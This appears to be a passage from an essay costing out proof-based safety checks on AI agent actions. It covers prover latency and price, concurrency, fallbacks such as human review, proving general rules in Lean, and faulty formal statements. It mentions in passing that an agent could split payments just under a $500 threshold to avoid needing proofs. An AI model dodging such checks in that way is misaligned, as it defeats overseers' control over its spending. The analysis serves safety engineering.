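3. Choose the success rate the task needs. If all n actions in a task need proofs and the whole task should succeed with probability r, each proof needs a success rate of at least r^(1/n), assuming that failures are independent.
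4. Measure the share of proofs that arrive within the time limit, and decide how slow the slowest acceptable case can be.
5. Multiply the number of actions per second by the average number of seconds per proof. The result is the average number of proofs running at once.
6. Decide what the system does when no proof arrives. It can refuse the action, delay it, ask a person or switch to a backup.

A prover needs a very high success rate per action if a task contains many actions. To complete 95% of 100-action tasks without a missing proof, it must succeed on 99.95% of actions.

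A prover that stops after five minutes without finding a proof also hasn't shown that the action is unsafe, because a proof may exist but be too long or too hard to find within that budget. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, but this applies only when no proof exists.

### An agent that acts every ten seconds

Suppose an agent acts every ten seconds, day and night, and each action needs a proof as hard as an average ProofBench problem. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 99% of the ProofBench problems, taking 285 seconds and costing $0.23 per problem.

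Each action then waits about 285 seconds. A new action arrives every ten seconds, so an average of 28.5 proofs run at once. The agent takes 8,640 actions a day, so the bill is about $1,990 a day, or $725,000 a year. About 86 actions a day get no proof.

The number of proofs running at once varies, so the system needs spare capacity. If actions arrived at random with the same average rate, room for 40 proofs would be enough about 98% of the time. With room for only 29, new actions would often queue.

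If failures are independent, the chance that all 100 actions get a proof is 0.99^100, or 37%. That figure is very uncertain because it rests on one failure in 100 problems. The true failure rate could plausibly be between 0.03% and 5.4%, which would put the chance anywhere from 97% down to under 1%. Failures may also cluster. If one type of action always fails, every task that needs it will fail, while tasks that don't need it may do better than 37%.

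Running 29 proofs at once works only if the agent can choose later actions before it sees the results of earlier ones, which many agents can't do. An agent that has to open a file before it decides what to change must wait for each proof before choosing its next action. If it takes ten seconds to choose and perform an action and 285 seconds to prove it safe, a 100-action task takes more than eight hours, compared with 17 minutes without waiting for proofs. The cost falls to about $67 a day, but only because the agent takes far fewer actions.

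If 5% of the proposed actions are unsafe and the prover spends $2 and 30 minutes on each before stopping, these 432 actions a day add $864 in daily spending and nine more proof attempts running at once. A prover that also looks for disproofs could stop much sooner on some of them.

GPT-6.1 Sol would have to be 28 times faster for an average proof to fit into ten seconds. It is already about three times faster than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which averaged 14 minutes 49 seconds per problem, according to Vals AI.

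Even an instant prover could miss the deadline, because Lean can take more than ten seconds to check a proof. Lean probably spends much of that time running tactics, so a system could save time by sending the checker a finished proof object. Necula and Lee's checks took milliseconds because the proofs were small and the logic was simple.

With a fixed rule, by contrast, a solver that takes a tenth of a second per action barely delays the agent and is busy only 1% of the time on average.

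### A code merge and a software release

A team can often wait an hour before merging a change to a shared program. Suppose the team makes 50 such changes a day and each needs one proof. At GPT-6.1 Sol's ProofBench rates, the proofs would cost $11.50 a day and take less than five minutes each on average. There would be a 61% chance that all 50 changes get a proof.

If the first prover fails, the team has time within the hour to try a different one, such as AlephProver. At the provers' average ProofBench times, the two attempts would take about 23 minutes in total. But a problem the first prover couldn't solve could take much longer. AlephProver's most expensive ProofBench proof took 69 minutes, so it would have missed the one-hour deadline.

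Harder proofs can take too long for a merge. Logical Intelligence reports that Aleph's PutnamBench proofs took an average of 6 hours 9 minutes and cost an average of $73.98. At those rates, the average proof would arrive five hours too late for a merge, and 50 proofs a day would cost about $3,700.

A major software release may be able to wait a week. Suppose it has 200 proof obligations, each about as hard for Aleph as a PutnamBench problem. Proving them all would cost about $14,800 and take 1,230 hours of running time. With eight proofs running at a time, the work could finish in 154 hours, just under a week.

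Running eight proofs at a time may be too few to finish all 200 on schedule, because Aleph's longest proof took more than 69 hours and would finish late if it started on the sixth day. With 13 running at once, all 200 would finish in time even if a 69-hour proof started last.

| Case | Average time per proof | Time allowed | Proofs running at once | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action every ten seconds, ProofBench rates | 4m 45s | 10 seconds | 29 | $1,990 a day |
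| 50 merges a day, ProofBench rates | 4m 45s | 1 hour | 0.2 | $11.50 a day |
| 50 merges a day, PutnamBench rates | 6h 9m | 1 hour | 13 | $3,700 a day |
| A release with 200 obligations, PutnamBench rates | 6h 9m | 1 week | 13 | $14,800 per release |

The budget for a release also needs a reserve for hard cases. Aleph's most expensive proof cost $1,468.74, about 20 times its average. With a cap of $100 per obligation, the last few proofs might still be unfinished at the end of the week, holding up the release.

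### When no proof arrives

Refusing an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. An agent can usually leave an email unsent, but a self-driving car can't stop making decisions on a motorway. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest a backup system for vehicles that has to meet fewer safety requirements and assumes less about the surroundings.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a way to keep a backup available at all times. An advanced controller proposes the next move, and the verifier checks that a simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety afterwards. If the check fails, the simpler controller takes over while recovery is still possible. Checking only a few steps ahead is a much smaller task than proving a whole journey safe.

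Asking a person is more flexible but adds to the bill. In the ten-second example, 86 actions a day have no proof. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, that is about seven hours of work a day. At $60 an hour, it adds $432 to the daily cost of $1,990. The full cost per action is then:

**cost per action = prover's cost + (chance of no proof × cost of the fallback) + (cost of the formal statement ÷ number of actions it covers)**

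The reviewer also sees a much higher share of unsafe actions than the agent normally proposes. Suppose one action in a thousand is unsafe and the specification catches all the unsafe ones. No unsafe action can get a proof, so the day's nine unsafe actions go to the reviewer along with 86 safe ones. The share of unsafe actions rises from 0.1% to about 9%. The proofs remove 99% of the review work, but safety now depends on how carefully the reviewer examines the rest. A reviewer who gets used to approving almost everything would let the unsafe actions through.

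### Proving in advance

The cheapest arrangement is usually to prove a general theorem once and check only its conditions before each action. Here is a payment rule in Lean, with a proof that it never lets total spending exceed the limit:

```
def pay (limit spent amount : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  if spent + amount ≤ limit then spent + amount else spent

theorem never_over (limit spent amount : ℕ) (h : spent ≤ limit) :
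    pay limit spent amount ≤ limit := by
  unfold pay
  split <;> omega
```

The function `pay` returns the new total if the payment fits within the limit, and otherwise returns the old one. The theorem holds for every limit and every amount, so spending that starts within the limit stays within it after any number of payments. Checking each payment takes one addition and one comparison, and doesn't require running a prover.

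The theorem doesn't show that the bank uses `pay` or that the agent has no other way to spend money. The team still has to make sure every payment goes through the function.

Necula describes a similar trade between proofs and checks. If a supplier can't easily prove that an array access stays within bounds, they can add a check to the program before that access. The check makes the proof easier but adds a little work each time the program runs.

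Proving even a very hard theorem can cost little per action if the cost is spread over many actions. At ProofBench prices, a general proof that cost as much as Aleph's most expensive one would pay for itself after about 6,400 actions. The agent that acts every ten seconds would take that many actions in less than 18 hours. After a year, the proof would have cost about 0.05 cents per action.

Reusing stored proofs helps less if some actions are always new. If 90% of actions match an obligation the system has already proved, the average cost falls to 2.3 cents and the average number of proofs running at once falls to about three. But one action in ten still waits nearly five minutes, which may be too slow for the task.

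An agent can also prove a whole plan before it starts. Suppose a proof for a 100-action plan takes ten times as much time and money as a proof for one action. Proving the plan then costs $2.30 instead of $23, and the task takes a little over an hour instead of more than eight. If the prover succeeds on more than 37% of such plans, the agent will also complete more tasks with every action covered by a proof than it would by proving each action separately.

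Proving a plan could easily be more than ten times as hard as proving one action. The plan has to allow for whatever the agent may find along the way, such as a missing file or a changed price. Like any long proof, the proof of a plan is most promising when it divides into parts that the prover can handle separately. If something happens that the plan didn't allow for, the agent has to stop and prove a new one.

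Requiring proofs only for high-stakes actions reduces the cost in proportion to the share of actions that need them. If 1% of the agent's actions need a proof, the proofs would cost about $20 a day at ProofBench rates. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise want to start with the systems that could cause the greatest disasters, such as nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

If an action has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing damage that a proof would prevent, a $0.23 proof is worth buying when that damage would exceed $2,300. The true threshold is higher because this calculation leaves out the loss from delaying the action while the proof is found.

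The rule that decides which actions are high-stakes must be reliable. If it requires proofs only for payments over $500, an agent could make 100 payments of $499 without any proof. A limit on total spending would prevent this.

### The cost of the formal statement

A proof of the wrong statement can allow a dangerous action, and the checker won't detect the error. Vals AI had Lean experts write the ProofBench statements and then had the statements reviewed a second time. People also wrote PutnamBench's statements, but Aleph found 28, about 4% of the set, that didn't match the original problems. Logical Intelligence then checked each correction by hand.

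If an agent needed a newly written statement for each of its 8,640 daily actions and 4% were faulty, it would produce about 360 faulty statements a day. A person who spent five minutes checking each statement would need 720 hours to check one day's output. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of specifications, with AI helping them to find gaps. At this rate, people can stay in charge only if they write general rules instead of a statement for each action.

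General rules also spread the cost of expert work. Suppose a specialist spends 40 hours on a payment rule at $100 an hour, for a total of $4,000. If the rule covers the agent's 3.15 million actions in a year, that comes to about an eighth of a cent per action. If it covers only 200 obligations in one release, the cost is $20 per obligation, more than a quarter of the average cost of an Aleph proof.

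Before relying on a rule, a team can test it on actions that people have already judged to be safe or unsafe. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using AI to find cases where two proposed specifications give different results. A person then has to decide only those cases, and each decision can show where a rule is too strict or too loose.
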